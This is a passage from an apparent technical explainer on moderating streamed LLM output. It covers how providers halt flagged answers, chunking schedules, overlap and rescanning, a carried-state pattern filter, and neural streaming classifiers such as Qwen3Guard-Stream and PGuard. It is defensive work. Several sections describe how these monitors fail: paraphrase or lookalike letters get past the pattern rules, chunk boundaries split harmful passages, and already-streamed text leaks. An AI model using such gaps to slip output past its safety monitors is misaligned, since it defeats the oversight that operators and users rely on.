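Once a classifier flags an answer, the service has to stop the model and tell the client why the text has ended. Azure ends the stream with `content_filter` as the finish reason, and NeMo Guardrails sends an error object. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, organisations that have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data can receive a `cyber_policy` error mid-stream.

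On Anthropic's Claude models, a flag arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that monitoring based only on error rates will therefore miss these events. A client that ignores the stop reason might also present a partial answer as complete. In the padlock case, the user would see only a sentence naming two tools, with no sign that a classifier had stopped the response.

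The service can replace the answer. Bedrock's block action substitutes a message that the operator wrote in advance. Anthropic also lets a second model take over. The sample request in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* names Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute if a classifier stops Claude Fable 5. Developers can list up to three substitutes, or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of violation. For some types, Anthropic recommends no substitute and the refusal stands.

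If the flag comes partway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text already on the screen. A marker in the stream shows where the first model stopped, and the second model reads the partial text and continues from there. The padlock answer might begin with the first model's text naming the two tools and end with the second model's suggestion to call a locksmith. If the developer didn't ask for streaming, Anthropic omits the partial answer and the second model starts from the beginning.

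When there is no substitute, Anthropic tells developers to treat a partial answer as incomplete and discard it. Microsoft similarly expects the developer's application to remove text that its filters flag late in asynchronous mode. In both cases the company can only send a signal, and whether the text disappears depends on the developer's code.

### The conversation history

Removing flagged text from the screen does not by itself remove it from the conversation history. A language model has no memory of its own between turns, so the application typically resends the earlier messages each time the user writes. If those messages still include the flagged exchange, it can affect all later responses.

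Anthropic requires developers to reset the context after a refusal by removing or rewording the turn that caused it, or by clearing the whole history. If they don't, the refusals continue. One false alarm can therefore end a long, harmless conversation unless the application removes only the turn that triggered it.

When a second model has taken over partway through, the developer must keep the text and the marker between the two models, but drop the first model's private reasoning from before the marker and any request that model made to a tool that runs on the client's side. Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model finished the conversation and sends later turns directly to it, so that the first model doesn't refuse again at every turn. It stores a hash (a short code computed from the conversation), not the messages themselves.

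Flagged text can also remain in saved records. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, advises developers who handle sensitive content to save redactions to the session record immediately, because the program could stop before its next save and leave the original text there. Assuncao's design deliberately stores every blocked or flagged exchange, with a label, as training data for later classifiers. Text the user never saw could stay in that database for years, so the operator has to protect it like any other sensitive record.

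### Who pays for a stopped answer

Developers still pay for stopped answers. In both of Azure's modes, Microsoft charges for the prompt and all tokens the model generated before the filter acted. Anthropic charges for the prompt and the output already streamed. Under the chunk policy in the padlock trace, the developer would pay for about 32 output tokens by Microsoft's wording and 20 by Anthropic's. If a second Claude model then continues the answer, the developer pays for both attempts.

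Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output in only three categories: biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The charge is meant to discourage people from trying to get around the safeguards at scale, and Anthropic limits it to categories where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for early refusals about cybersecurity, for example. It does charge for mid-stream refusals in every category, so developers pay for false alarms as well as correct flags.

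Releasing text before checking it can also affect a developer's legal cover. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment gives customers some protection against copyright claims over its models' output, but it may not apply to text that the asynchronous filter flags as protected only after the text has been sent. The developer of the application that displayed "Hey Jude" might have to deal with the song's publisher without Microsoft's help.

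OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk and emails a warning to an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high levels. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can send a code for each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person rather than the whole organisation.

### What removal can't undo

Removing text from the screen prevents most of the harm to a user who never wanted to see an insult or a graphic passage, because the user has read little of it by then. Under Azure's limit of 1,000 characters, a model writing 80 tokens a second produces the extra text, roughly 170 words, in about three seconds. Most people read around four words a second, so someone following along has read perhaps a dozen of those words when the text disappears.

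Removing text after it has been sent does little against a user who wants to keep it. The user can record everything that arrives with a browser's built-in tools or, more easily, take a screenshot. Someone who connects to the service with their own program can ignore the instruction to remove the text. Removal is weakest for the content that operators most want to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon, because that content is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who are looking for it, and they have the most reason to keep a copy.

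Tool calls are harder to undo than text. Many models can request actions, such as sending an email or running a command, which the application carries out before returning the result to the model. If the application acts as soon as the request appears in the stream, a later flag can stop the answer but can't unsend the email. The history may also become misleading. Under Anthropic's rules for a change of model, the developer removes the first model's client-side tool requests, so the second model would have no record of any that the application had already carried out.

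Checks on the user's request can also flag a problem after the model has started working. OpenAI's toolkit for agents runs these checks alongside the model by default, so the model may already have used tools when a request fails one. Developers can make the model wait for the check instead, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent before the check finishes would be too costly or risky.

The surest protection is to check a requested action before carrying it out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer support agent requests to cancel an order. The program records the request and pauses, a person approves or rejects it, and the run resumes from the same point. This works whether or not the text is streaming. OpenAI also advises developers to attach checks to the tool, because its general output checks run only on the agent that produces the final answer, and in a system with several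 agents an earlier one may already have acted.

### When is it reasonable to release first?

Speed is the main reason to choose the asynchronous filter. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a web development toolkit, covers complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. It includes a fix that some users have reported, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. A developer who does this also changes the safety policy, perhaps without meaning to, because text is then released before it is checked. The page also suggests smoothing the text, which can make the display less jerky while Azure still checks text before release.

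Supporters can also point out that the output classifier is rarely the only safeguard. The model declines many harmful requests, and a check on the user's request can stop others before the model writes anything. In a tool that helps employees draft emails, the only problem that remains may be an occasional swear word, and few people would accept a slower tool to avoid seeing one for three seconds. OpenAI recommends streaming for low-risk applications like this and waiting when an application must meet strict compliance rules.

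A longer classifier call increases both the time saved by releasing text before checking it and the amount of text that can reach the user before a flag, which weakens the argument from speed. In the padlock trace, where calls are short, releasing first shows the first word about 150 ms sooner, mostly by avoiding the wait to fill a chunk, and releases 12 more tokens. If each call took two seconds, checking first would delay the first word by more than two seconds, which users would notice. But if the operator released first, the user would have the complete instructions before the flag, because the model finishes all 160 tokens in 2,000 ms and the verdict on the third chunk would not arrive until 2,375 ms after the model started.

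An operator with a fast classifier has little reason to release text before checking it. With a slow classifier, releasing first means accepting that users will sometimes see an entire harmful answer. That may be acceptable for swear words in a drafting tool, but not for weapon instructions or in a chatbot for children. Other safeguards don't change this much, because any harmful answer that reaches the output classifier has already got past them.

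An operator can set different policies for different actions, though. The drafting tool could show its text immediately but wait for a check before sending an email.

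## How should the text be divided for scoring?

When a service checks text before releasing it, the delay includes the time to collect a chunk of text as well as the time to score it. In the padlock trace, filling a ten-token chunk took 125 ms and scoring it took 36 ms. Longer chunks give the classifier more context and need fewer calls, but the user waits longer for each chunk.

### Schedules

Yu and colleagues describe a safety check by its schedule, the list of positions at which the service calls the classifier. For an answer y of T tokens, they write

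Γ(y) = (γ_1, γ_2, …, γ_K), where 1 ≤ γ_1 < γ_2 < … < γ_K ≤ T

The service makes K calls. In call number k, the classifier scores the request together with the answer up to token γ_k. The usual ways of dividing an answer differ only in their lists:

- every token: (1, 2, 3, …, T)
- fixed chunks of c tokens: (c, 2c, 3c, …, T)
- sentences: (τ_1, τ_2, …, T), where each τ is the next position at which a sentence ends
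- the complete response: (T)

The service must be able to choose where to make each scoring call from the text written so far. It can't plan a call for just before the instructions begin, though that would be an excellent place, because nobody can identify that point until the model has written past it.

The table applies the four schedules to a 160-token answer at 80 tokens a second. Its last column assumes that the classifier rereads the whole answer so far at every call, as SentGuard does.

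| Schedule | Calls | First call | Tokens read in all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 160 | 12.5 ms | 12,880 |
| Sentences of about 10 tokens | 16 | 125 ms | 1,360 |
| Fixed chunks of 50 tokens | 4 | 625 ms | 460 |
| Complete response | 1 | 2,000 ms | 160 |

Scoring every token gives the earliest warning, but at 36 ms a call, one copy of SentGuard would need 5.8 seconds to score an answer that takes two seconds to generate. Only a classifier that does very little work per token can score this often.

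Frequent calls also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each call had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer, independently of the others, 16 calls would flag 1.6% of safe answers and 160 calls would flag 14.8%. Neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical, so their errors tend to coincide and the real increase would be smaller.

Yu and colleagues prefer to score sentences because, they argue, single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. But a classifier that scores every token also sees all the preceding text, and lacks only the rest of the current phrase. Their experiments don't show which unit works better, because the streaming test presents answers one sentence at a time, even to the version of Qwen3Guard built to score tokens. That version still raised fewer false alarms than SentGuard on two of the five test sets. A fair comparison would run one classifier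 at several chunk sizes.

### Where does a sentence end?

SentGuard uses a simple pattern to split text into sentences, ending each one at a comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, in either the English or the Chinese form. Because commas count, many of these "sentences" are clauses, which helps explain why they average only ten tokens.

According to Yu and colleagues, the pattern doesn't treat abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses or code specially. They give no separate results for such text. Applied by hand, the rule splits "Dr. Lee paid $3.50." into three chunks, "Dr.", "Lee paid $3." and "50.", so a four-word sentence requires three calls. When the model has written only as far as "$3.", the service can't determine whether the dot ends a sentence or is a decimal point.

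Lists cause the opposite problem. Take a numbered shopping list with one item per line:

```
1. Flour
2. Eggs
3. Milk
```

The rule splits the list "1. Flour 2. Eggs 3. Milk" after each period, which produces "1.", "Flour 2." and "Eggs 3.", and holds "Milk" until the next boundary. The service therefore scores each item only after the model has started the next one. A bulleted version of the list would contain no boundaries, so the service would collect the whole list before scoring any of it.

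Code can produce both very short and very long chunks. The Python expression `os.path.join(a, b)` breaks after "os.", after "path." and after the comma. The following lines contain none of the listed marks, so they would all go into one chunk with whatever follows:

```
total = 0
for n in prices:
    total = total + n
```

The rule's effect also depends on the language. Thai writers usually leave the end of a sentence unmarked, so a Thai answer could form a single chunk and be scored only once it is complete. Hindi traditionally ends a sentence with a vertical stroke that isn't on SentGuard's list, so SentGuard would divide such text only at commas, question marks and exclamation marks.

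For SentGuard, a badly placed boundary changes when a check happens but doesn't hide any text, because every call includes the whole prefix. If the splitter breaks "$3.50" after "$3.", the next call still includes the full price. Extra boundaries waste computation, and missing ones make the answer appear to stall. The classifier may also be less reliable on unpunctuated text, because the same splitter prepared its training prefixes and dropped anything after the last punctuation mark. If an answer ended with an unpunctuated list, the training data included that list only as part of the complete response.

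An operator can reduce these problems by setting a minimum and a maximum chunk length. For example, the service could ignore punctuation until a chunk has five tokens and call the classifier at 30 tokens whether or not a sentence has ended. At 80 tokens a second, the user would wait at most 375 ms for a chunk to fill, in any language. Some prefixes would end in the middle of a sentence, so the operator would need to retest a classifier trained on whole sentences.

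### Counting tokens or characters

Many products avoid the problem by dividing the text after a fixed number of tokens or characters. NeMo Guardrails collects 200 tokens by default. Agents built on Amazon Bedrock send text to their guardrail every 50 characters (about eight words) by default. The 160-token answer has roughly 700 characters, so it would need about 15 calls on Bedrock but only one in NeMo Guardrails, because it would end before filling the first chunk.

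AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* says that a larger interval produces larger chunks and fewer calls. In its example, an interval of three characters splits "Hello, I am an Agent" into six pieces, the first three being "Hel", "lo, " and "I am". Some pieces have four characters because the interval is a minimum. The page doesn't specify whether each call includes earlier text, which matters a great deal when a chunk holds only eight words.

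A buffer's size can be set in characters or tokens, and the two are easy to confuse. Kong sells a gateway with a plug-in that can send model output to the same AWS guardrail service, and Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* uses a buffer of 50 as its example. Kong counts tokens, so its chunk is about 220 characters long, more than four times the Bedrock default of 50 characters. Like AWS, Kong says that smaller buffers reject bad text sooner but require more calls. By default the plug-in checks only the user's request, so the buffer size doesn't affect safety until the developer turns on output checks.

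NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as a search for invented facts. It says 128-token chunks reduce the delay but risk missing violations that cross from one chunk into the next. The article reports no measurements of either effect.

### What a boundary can hide

A classifier that reads each chunk alone could clear two chunks that it would flag if it read them together. In the padlock answer, chunk 2 names two tools and chunk 3 explains how to move them. The list of tools is harmless by itself, and "Slide the flat one in and turn it gently" could be advice about a stuck drawer.

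Splitting can also cause false alarms. If one chunk ends with "You should never" and the next begins "heat a sealed can on the stove", the second chunk reads like dangerous advice.

A short calculation shows how often this happens. If a passage of L tokens starts at a random point in a stream divided into chunks of c tokens, and L is no larger than c, the chance that a boundary splits it is

(L − 1) ÷ c

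For a 20-token passage, that is 9.5% with 200-token chunks, 15% with 128 and 38% with 50. NVIDIA is therefore right that smaller chunks split more passages, but its default still splits almost one in ten. (The classifier may still recognise the harm from one half, so these figures are upper limits on what the boundary alone can hide.)

### How much does NeMo reread?

The simplest remedy is to overlap the chunks by repeating the end of one at the start of the next check. NeMo Guardrails carries over 50 tokens by default, though the descriptions in NVIDIA's documentation aren't clearly consistent about whether those 50 count towards the 200-token chunk size.

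NVIDIA's configuration guide is the most explicit. In its diagram, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400, after which the client receives tokens 201 to 400. From the second check onwards, the classifier therefore reads 250 tokens, made up of 200 new tokens and 50 tokens of earlier context.

NVIDIA's reference pages are less clear about whether the chunk size includes the context tokens. *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer* says that the buffer fills to the chunk size and then keeps the context tokens for the next round, but not whether the kept tokens count toward the next chunk. *nemo_microservices.types.shared.output_rails_streaming_config* defines the chunk size as the size of the block that the checks read, which could include the context. If it does, the second check would cover tokens 151 to 350, and a 1,000-token answer would need seven calls instead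 of five.

The diagram is the better source because it gives explicit token numbers. A developer who needs certainty can log the text that the second check receives and count its tokens. The buffer's reference page lists defaults of 10 tokens per chunk and 5 of context, so a developer who creates the buffer directly, without the usual configuration, gets far smaller chunks than the guide describes.

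### Overlap, rescanning and carried state

With an overlap of k tokens, every passage of up to k + 1 tokens appears in full in at least one check. NeMo's defaults guarantee this for passages of up to 51 tokens, or about 38 words. A longer passage can still be split so that no single check contains all of it. For a 100-token passage, the chance of this is 24.5%, compared with 49.5% without overlap. Overlap also can't connect a list of materials in the second paragraph with the instructions in the eighth.

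Rescanning the whole prefix solves this, since each call includes everything the model has written. The cost grows quickly with the length of the answer, though. With m chunks of c tokens, the classifier reads

c × m × (m + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. With ten-token chunks, a 160-token answer requires 1,360 tokens of reading. An answer ten times as long requires 128,800, almost 95 times as much. SentGuard's training also stopped at 2,048 tokens per example, so on a longer answer it would have to judge prefixes of a length it never saw in training.

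The third option is to carry the classifier's state forward, as the guard from Lenin and colleagues does, so that the classifier reads each token only once. The table compares the options on a 1,600-token answer split into 200-token chunks, so every option requires eight calls.

| Method | Tokens read | Text that no single check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Each chunk alone | 1,600 | any passage that crosses a boundary |
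| Overlap of 50 tokens | 1,950 | some passages longer than 51 tokens |
| Whole prefix each time | 7,200 | none |
| Carried state | 1,600 | none, if the state keeps what matters |

The difficulty is the condition in the last row, that the state keeps what matters. Whether it does can be determined mathematically for fixed text patterns, but has to be tested by experiment for a neural classifier.

### Frost's rules

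*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Christopher Frost, August 2026, since revised) proves that a filter with carried state can replace full rescanning without changing which chunk the service withholds. This matters because a filter that finds a match one chunk late has already released it, even if it finds all the same matches in the finished text.

Frost limits the rules to a small pattern language. A pattern can contain fixed text, sets of characters (such as digits), alternatives, repetition, word boundaries and a wildcard for any character except a line break. Matching ignores capitalization. The language covers only ASCII, a set of 128 characters that includes the English alphabet, because the production system uses both Python and TypeScript, which can treat other characters differently.

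A policy is an ordered list of what Frost calls families. Each family has a label and exactly two patterns, and it is complete when both patterns have matched somewhere in the text so far, in either order. In symbols, family i has patterns r_i1 and r_i2, x is the prefix after the latest chunk, and

first(P, x) = the smallest i for which r_i1 and r_i2 both match somewhere in x

If no family is complete, the service releases the chunk. Otherwise it withholds the chunk and ends the stream. When one chunk completes two families, the order of the list determines which label the service records.

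Requiring two patterns makes a rule more selective. For instance, a rule could block text only if it contains both the name of a chemical and a phrase about heating it.

### Provisional and stable matches

Word boundaries complicate carried state because a whole-word match at the end of a prefix is provisional, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "cats". Once a space follows the word, no later text can undo the match.

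The paper's worked example has one family, which requires the whole words "color" and "shape". The model's text arrives in four chunks.

| Chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | provisional match | no match | release |
| "s " | colors | no match | no match | release |
| "color " | colors color | stable match | no match | release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | stable match | provisional match | withhold |

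The filter has to act on provisional matches at the end of a chunk, then discard them when the next chunk arrives. If it stored every match permanently, it would keep "color" from the first chunk and block "colors shape", which never contains the whole word "color". If it counted only stable matches, it would release "shape" in the fourth chunk and detect too late that the family was complete.

The filter matches each pattern with a nondeterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks every partial match still in progress. Between chunks, it stores three things for each pattern: the partial matches, the last character, and whether a stable match has occurred. When a new character arrives, the filter uses it to resolve any undecided word boundary, advances or drops each partial match, and allows a new match to start there. At the end of a chunk, it copies the automaton and checks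 whether the pattern would match if the text stopped at that point. It uses the result for the release decision and then discards the copy.

### The theorem

Frost's full result is that the two methods make the same decision at the end of each chunk, up to and including the first decision to block. This holds for every policy in this language, every text and every way of dividing the text into chunks.

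The proof has two stages. The first covers a single pattern, one character at a time. Before any text arrives, the stored state and a fresh scan agree. If they agree on some prefix, they also agree after one more character, because any match in progress either began earlier and the filter has already stored it, or begins with that character and the filter adds it. The temporary copy then gives the same answer as a fresh scan of text that ends there.

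The second stage works chunk by chunk. If every pattern gives the same answer under both methods, the same families are complete, and the list order gives the same label. Both methods decide before releasing the chunk, so they withhold the same chunk.

No fixed amount of overlap can achieve this. For example, a pattern might match "key", then any number of characters on the same line, then "lock". A filter that keeps the last 50 characters fails if 51 characters separate the two words, because "key" has left the overlap by the time "lock" arrives. A 500-character overlap fails in the same way when the gap is 501 characters. The automaton needs no stored text because it only has to track whether "key" has occurred on the current line.

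The theorem compares two methods on the same chunks, but the result can still depend on where a chunk ends. Under the example rule, a service releases "color shapes" if it arrives in one piece. If the same text arrives as "color shape" and then "s", the service withholds the first piece because "shape" at its end is a provisional match. Frost's claim that how upstream software divides the text becomes irrelevant to the decision is true only for matches that don't depend on the end of a chunk.

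### Tests and timings

A proof about an algorithm can't rule out mistakes in the code, so Frost also ran the 101,653 tests mentioned earlier. For 100,000 of them, Frost cut 10,000 generated texts into chunks in ten random ways each. These texts included near misses with one letter changed, unusual line breaks and non-ASCII characters. For the other 1,653, Frost took 37 examples that should trigger a rule and cut each one at every possible character.

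The test compared the Python filter, the TypeScript filter and a full rescan at the end of each chunk. Another 100,345 cases using a public set of rules produced no mismatch either. The production code can also run both methods on live text and block the answer if they disagree.

Frost measured speed on harmless text of 16,384 characters, or about 2,800 English words. The full rescans used Python's built-in pattern matcher. The times are medians of 25 runs on one computer.

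| Characters per chunk | Carried state | Full rescans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

Chunk size hardly affects the speed of the filter with carried state, because it reads each character once. The rescanning filter makes 256 passes with 64-character chunks and 32 with 512-character chunks. It is the faster of the two with 512-character chunks because it uses Python's built-in matcher, which is much faster per character. With 64-character chunks, it reads about 128 times as much text as the filter with carried state but takes only 3.2 times as long.

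Carried state compares better with rescanning as answers get longer. With 64-character chunks, doubling the answer's length roughly doubles the time with carried state and almost quadruples it with rescanning. If the same trends held for 512-character chunks, an answer four times as long would take about 120 ms with carried state and 200 ms with rescanning.

For pattern filters, the better method depends on the chunk size. NeMo's 200-token chunks are nearly 900 characters long, so ordinary rescanning would probably be faster for an answer of this length. Bedrock agents use 50-character chunks, and at that size carried state is three to six times faster. A single reader wouldn't notice the time either method takes, but the difference matters to a server that handles thousands of streams at once.

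Much of the speed comes from storing the automaton's moves for reuse. Without this, the filter took 216 ms with 64-character chunks. An attacker might try to exhaust the server's memory with thousands of unusual characters, so the filter treats all characters outside ASCII as one symbol and stores at most 4,096 moves per stream. The tests never used more than 364.

### What exact matching leaves out

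The filter withholds only the chunk that completes a family, so in the worked example the user still receives "colors color". This is more serious when chunks are short. Suppose a rule pairs the word "phone" with a number of the form 555-0142, and the text arrives one character at a time. The filter releases "555-014" and withholds the "2", so the user has only ten possible numbers to try.

A service could hold back any text that might be the start of a match. But with the "key" and "lock" pattern, it would have to hold the rest of every line that mentions a key, and most of those lines would be harmless. Larger chunks reduce the leak because more of a match tends to fall inside the chunk that the filter withholds, but the user waits longer for each chunk.

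Faithful matching also does not show that the rules catch harm. Frost describes the production policy, which has four families, as a small backstop. Paraphrasing gets past it, and so does replacing an English letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. Under the example rule, an answer with the British spelling "colour" would pass every check.

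## Which classifiers can follow a response as it is generated?

Frost's pattern filter needs little compute to follow an answer because it keeps its state between chunks, but it doesn't catch paraphrases. Neural classifiers catch them more reliably, and some can also keep state. These classifiers can be external, where a separate model reads the text, or native, where a small add-on reads the generating model's internal states.

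### Rereading or keeping state

If a classifier rereads the whole prefix at every call, its total work grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the two approaches using two versions of one classifier. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete response and writes its verdict in words, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as it arrives. To moderate a stream with Gen, the team resubmitted the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. This adds up to 40,800 tokens read for a 1,600-token answer and 161,600 for a 3,200-token answer, whereas Stream reads each token once. The measured times fit this pattern, growing almost linearly with answer length for Stream and much faster for Gen.

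Stream can work this way because it is built on a causal language model, in which each token's internal representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the model has processed "you first need" and the word "to" arrives, its results for the first three words are still valid. It keeps those results in a cache and runs only the new token through its layers. Language models use the same kind of cache when generating text. A classifier also needs a small output layer that turns the newest token's representation into a score.

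Many older moderation tools use encoders such as BERT, which represent each word using the words both before and after it. Each new word changes the representations of the earlier ones, so the encoder can't reuse what it computed for the shorter text. When Li and colleagues used ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to classify unfinished answers, it had to reprocess the whole prefix for each new token.

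Even with a cache, the computation per token grows as the response gets longer, because the model compares each new token with every earlier one. In answers of a few thousand tokens, that comparison takes little computation compared with running a token through the model's weights. Gen could also use a cache, since its prompt puts the conversation before the final request for a verdict. Each call would then process only the new chunk, the closing request and the verdict, which is three lines long for a response. That would remove most of the repeated processing, but Gen would still be classifying unfinished text after being trained on complete responses.

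A classifier can keep up with a generator only if it scores each token at least as fast as the generator writes it. Li and colleagues measured 1.25 ms per token for a seven-billion-parameter generator and 1.22 ms for a classifier of the same size. These times look too short for ordinary generation on one graphics processor, which would need several milliseconds per token just to read the model's 14 gigabytes of weights from memory. But it is believable that the two times are nearly equal, because the two models do almost the same computation for each token.

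### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two small classifiers, known as heads, to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model. One head judges the user's request when the message ends. The other judges the response at every token. If h is the list of numbers that the last layer computes for the newest token, the response head calculates

x = LayerNorm(W_pre h)

risk = softmax(W_risk x)

category = softmax(W_cat x)

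Each W is a table of learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The risk labels are safe, controversial and unsafe, and the category labels include violence and self-harm. The Qwen team flags a response only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer.

Training such a head requires a label for every token, and people disagree about where exactly a response turns harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team therefore found the first unsafe token automatically, starting from responses already labelled unsafe or controversial as a whole:

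1. For each prefix, several language models write continuations, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies the completed responses.
2. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, the prefix becomes a candidate.
3. A large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the candidate prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next, and judges whether it is already unsafe.
4. The first token at which both tests agree is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

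If nine out of ten continuations of the padlock opening, "To open a padlock without its key, you first need", give the instructions, the prefix passes the 85% test. Its tokens are still labelled safe, because Qwen's judge counts only harm already in the text and finds none. The forecasting classifier from Kavumba and colleagues learns from similar continuations and would give the same opening a high score.

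The procedure uses a lot of computation. With ten continuations per prefix, a 160-token response would need 1,600 continuations. The team runs the procedure only once, before training, and nobody has to label tokens by hand.

Classifiers lose some accuracy when they judge unfinished text. The table gives average F1 on responses, using the better result from strict and loose mode for each test set.

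| Test sets | Model size (billion parameters) | Gen, whole response | Stream, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| English | 4 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| English | 8 | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 84.9 | 81.9 |
| Chinese | 4 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Chinese | 8 | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual | 0.6 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| Multilingual | 4 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Multilingual | 8 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

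Stream loses between 1.8 and 3.6 points. In English, the four-billion-parameter version does slightly better than the one twice its size, and it would take less compute to run beside a generator.

*PGuard* compared the two eight-billion-parameter versions on another mix of response sets and found a similar gap, with an F1 of 86.6 for Gen and 83.0 for Stream. On two sets of harmless but suspicious-sounding material, Stream flagged 0.45% of safe responses and Gen flagged 1.63%. Stream's lower F1 in that comparison therefore seems to come from harm it missed.

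### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues used a cheaper way to label tokens for their Streaming Content Monitor. They first compared how likely each word was under an uncensored model and a safety-trained version of it, then asked a strong model to point out the harmful words, but they didn't trust the labels from either method. They finally had a language model label whole sentences, and marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful and the other words as safe.

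In the sentence "Slide the flat tool into the lock", this rule labels "slide", "flat", "tool" and "lock" as harmful and "the" and "into" as safe.

The labels therefore switch back and forth within a harmful passage, whereas Qwen's stay unsafe after the boundary. The switching suits the monitor's stopping rule, which counts harmful tokens and ends the answer at the k-th.

A classifier trained only on such labels could learn which words look bad and miss what the response is doing. During training, the monitor therefore has a second scorer, which reads the last token's representation and judges the response as a whole. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

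L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic

L_tok measures errors on tokens and L_hol errors on whole responses, while α and β set the balance. L_logic links the two scorers:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok)

Here c_hol is the whole-response score and c_tok is the highest token score. If the response scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If some token reaches 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. This trains the monitor to give at least one token a high score in every harmful response. The penalty does little to discourage high token scores in harmless responses. A response score of 0.1 with a highest token score of 0.9 adds only 0.01, so the monitor has to learn from the token labels not to flag harmless responses. After training, Li and colleagues remove the whole-response scorer.

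They compared the monitor with classifiers of the same size trained on complete responses. The scores are F1, averaged over harmful and harmless responses.

| Size (billion parameters) | Ordinary classifier, whole responses | Ordinary classifier, prefixes | Monitor, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

Training on tokens recovers nearly all the performance that ordinary classifiers lose on prefixes. The seven-billion-parameter monitor also beats its counterpart on whole responses. However, that counterpart did worse than the much smaller counterparts, so its training may have gone badly.

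All these responses come from the collection that supplied the training data. *PGuard* also reports an F1 of 97.3 for the monitor on that collection, but an average of 78.2 over eight sets and only 59.0 on XSTest. In a sample of harmless real conversations, the monitor flagged 9.06% of responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.94%. The monitor's training method works, but its labels seem to carry over poorly to other kinds of text.

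### PGuard reads the generator's own states

*PGuard* reuses the generator's computation instead of processing the text from scratch, as an external classifier must. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of several thousand numbers representing that token in context. PGuard reads these lists at three layers, such as 20, 24 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B, without changing the generator's computation.

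Signs of harm can show up at different depths for different tokens, so PGuard learns how much weight to give each layer. For the list h_i from layer i, it computes

s_i = w · h_i

g_i = e^(s_i) ÷ (sum of e^(s_j) over the three layers)

x = g_1 h_1 + g_2 h_2 + g_3 h_3

If the three scores s are 2, 1 and 0, the weights g are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the mixture x comes mostly from the first layer. The weights can change from one token to the next. The team picks the three layers beforehand by training the same mechanism on a larger set of candidate layers.

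The simplest version of PGuard classifies x directly and keeps no state of its own. Another version keeps running averages for each layer:

m_t = α h_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1), with α = 1 − e^(−1/λ)

With λ = 10, a token ten places back counts 37% as much as the newest one, and with λ = 100 it counts 90%. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of λ, so it can track both the latest tokens and longer stretches of the answer. A third version uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of its old state to keep at each token. Its state starts as a summary of the user's request and takes up less than two kilobytes, however long the answer grows.

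Classifiers judge responses more accurately when they keep state from earlier tokens. On Qwen3.5-9B, average F1 was 79.5 without state, 83.3 with running averages and 86.0 with the GRU. On Qwen3-8B the running averages did best, so neither method is always better. State also makes the scores steadier. With running averages, the risk score stayed above 0.5 for 50 tokens in a row in about 93% of flagged samples, compared with 60–69% without state. An operator who stops an answer only after several tokens in a row are scored as harmful would therefore miss fewer detections with state.

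### What PGuard costs to run

The extra arithmetic is small, but it runs in the loop that generates tokens for every user on the server, so a badly placed pause delays them all. *PGuard* reduces this overhead in several ways, two of which matter most for streaming.

One option is to score only every p-th token. PGuard still reads every token and updates its state, but it runs the final classification only when a score is due. With p = 10, this removes 90% of the classifications. Serving programs record a fixed sequence of operations and replay it for every token, so PGuard splits the recording in two, and the server replays the scoring part only for tokens that will be scored.

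The other is to deliver scores without blocking the main processor. The graphics processor computes the score, but the program that acts on it runs on the main processor. If the main processor stops to wait for each score, it can't queue the next piece of work. PGuard copies the scores to the main processor in the background and reads them when the two processors would synchronise anyway.

With the GRU version on a 122-billion-parameter model, background copying cut the loss of output speed from 3.21% to 1.29%, and scoring at intervals cut it to 0.92%. Background copying did not reduce the loss for the version without state on the same model.

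With all the chosen optimisations, PGuard lowered the total number of tokens that model produced per second by 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on the version and the length of the request. The tests ran eight requests at a time, a light load for a public service. The results also contain some noise. In one test on a smaller model, the server ran 0.88% faster with PGuard than without it, so differences of less than a percentage point between versions mean little.

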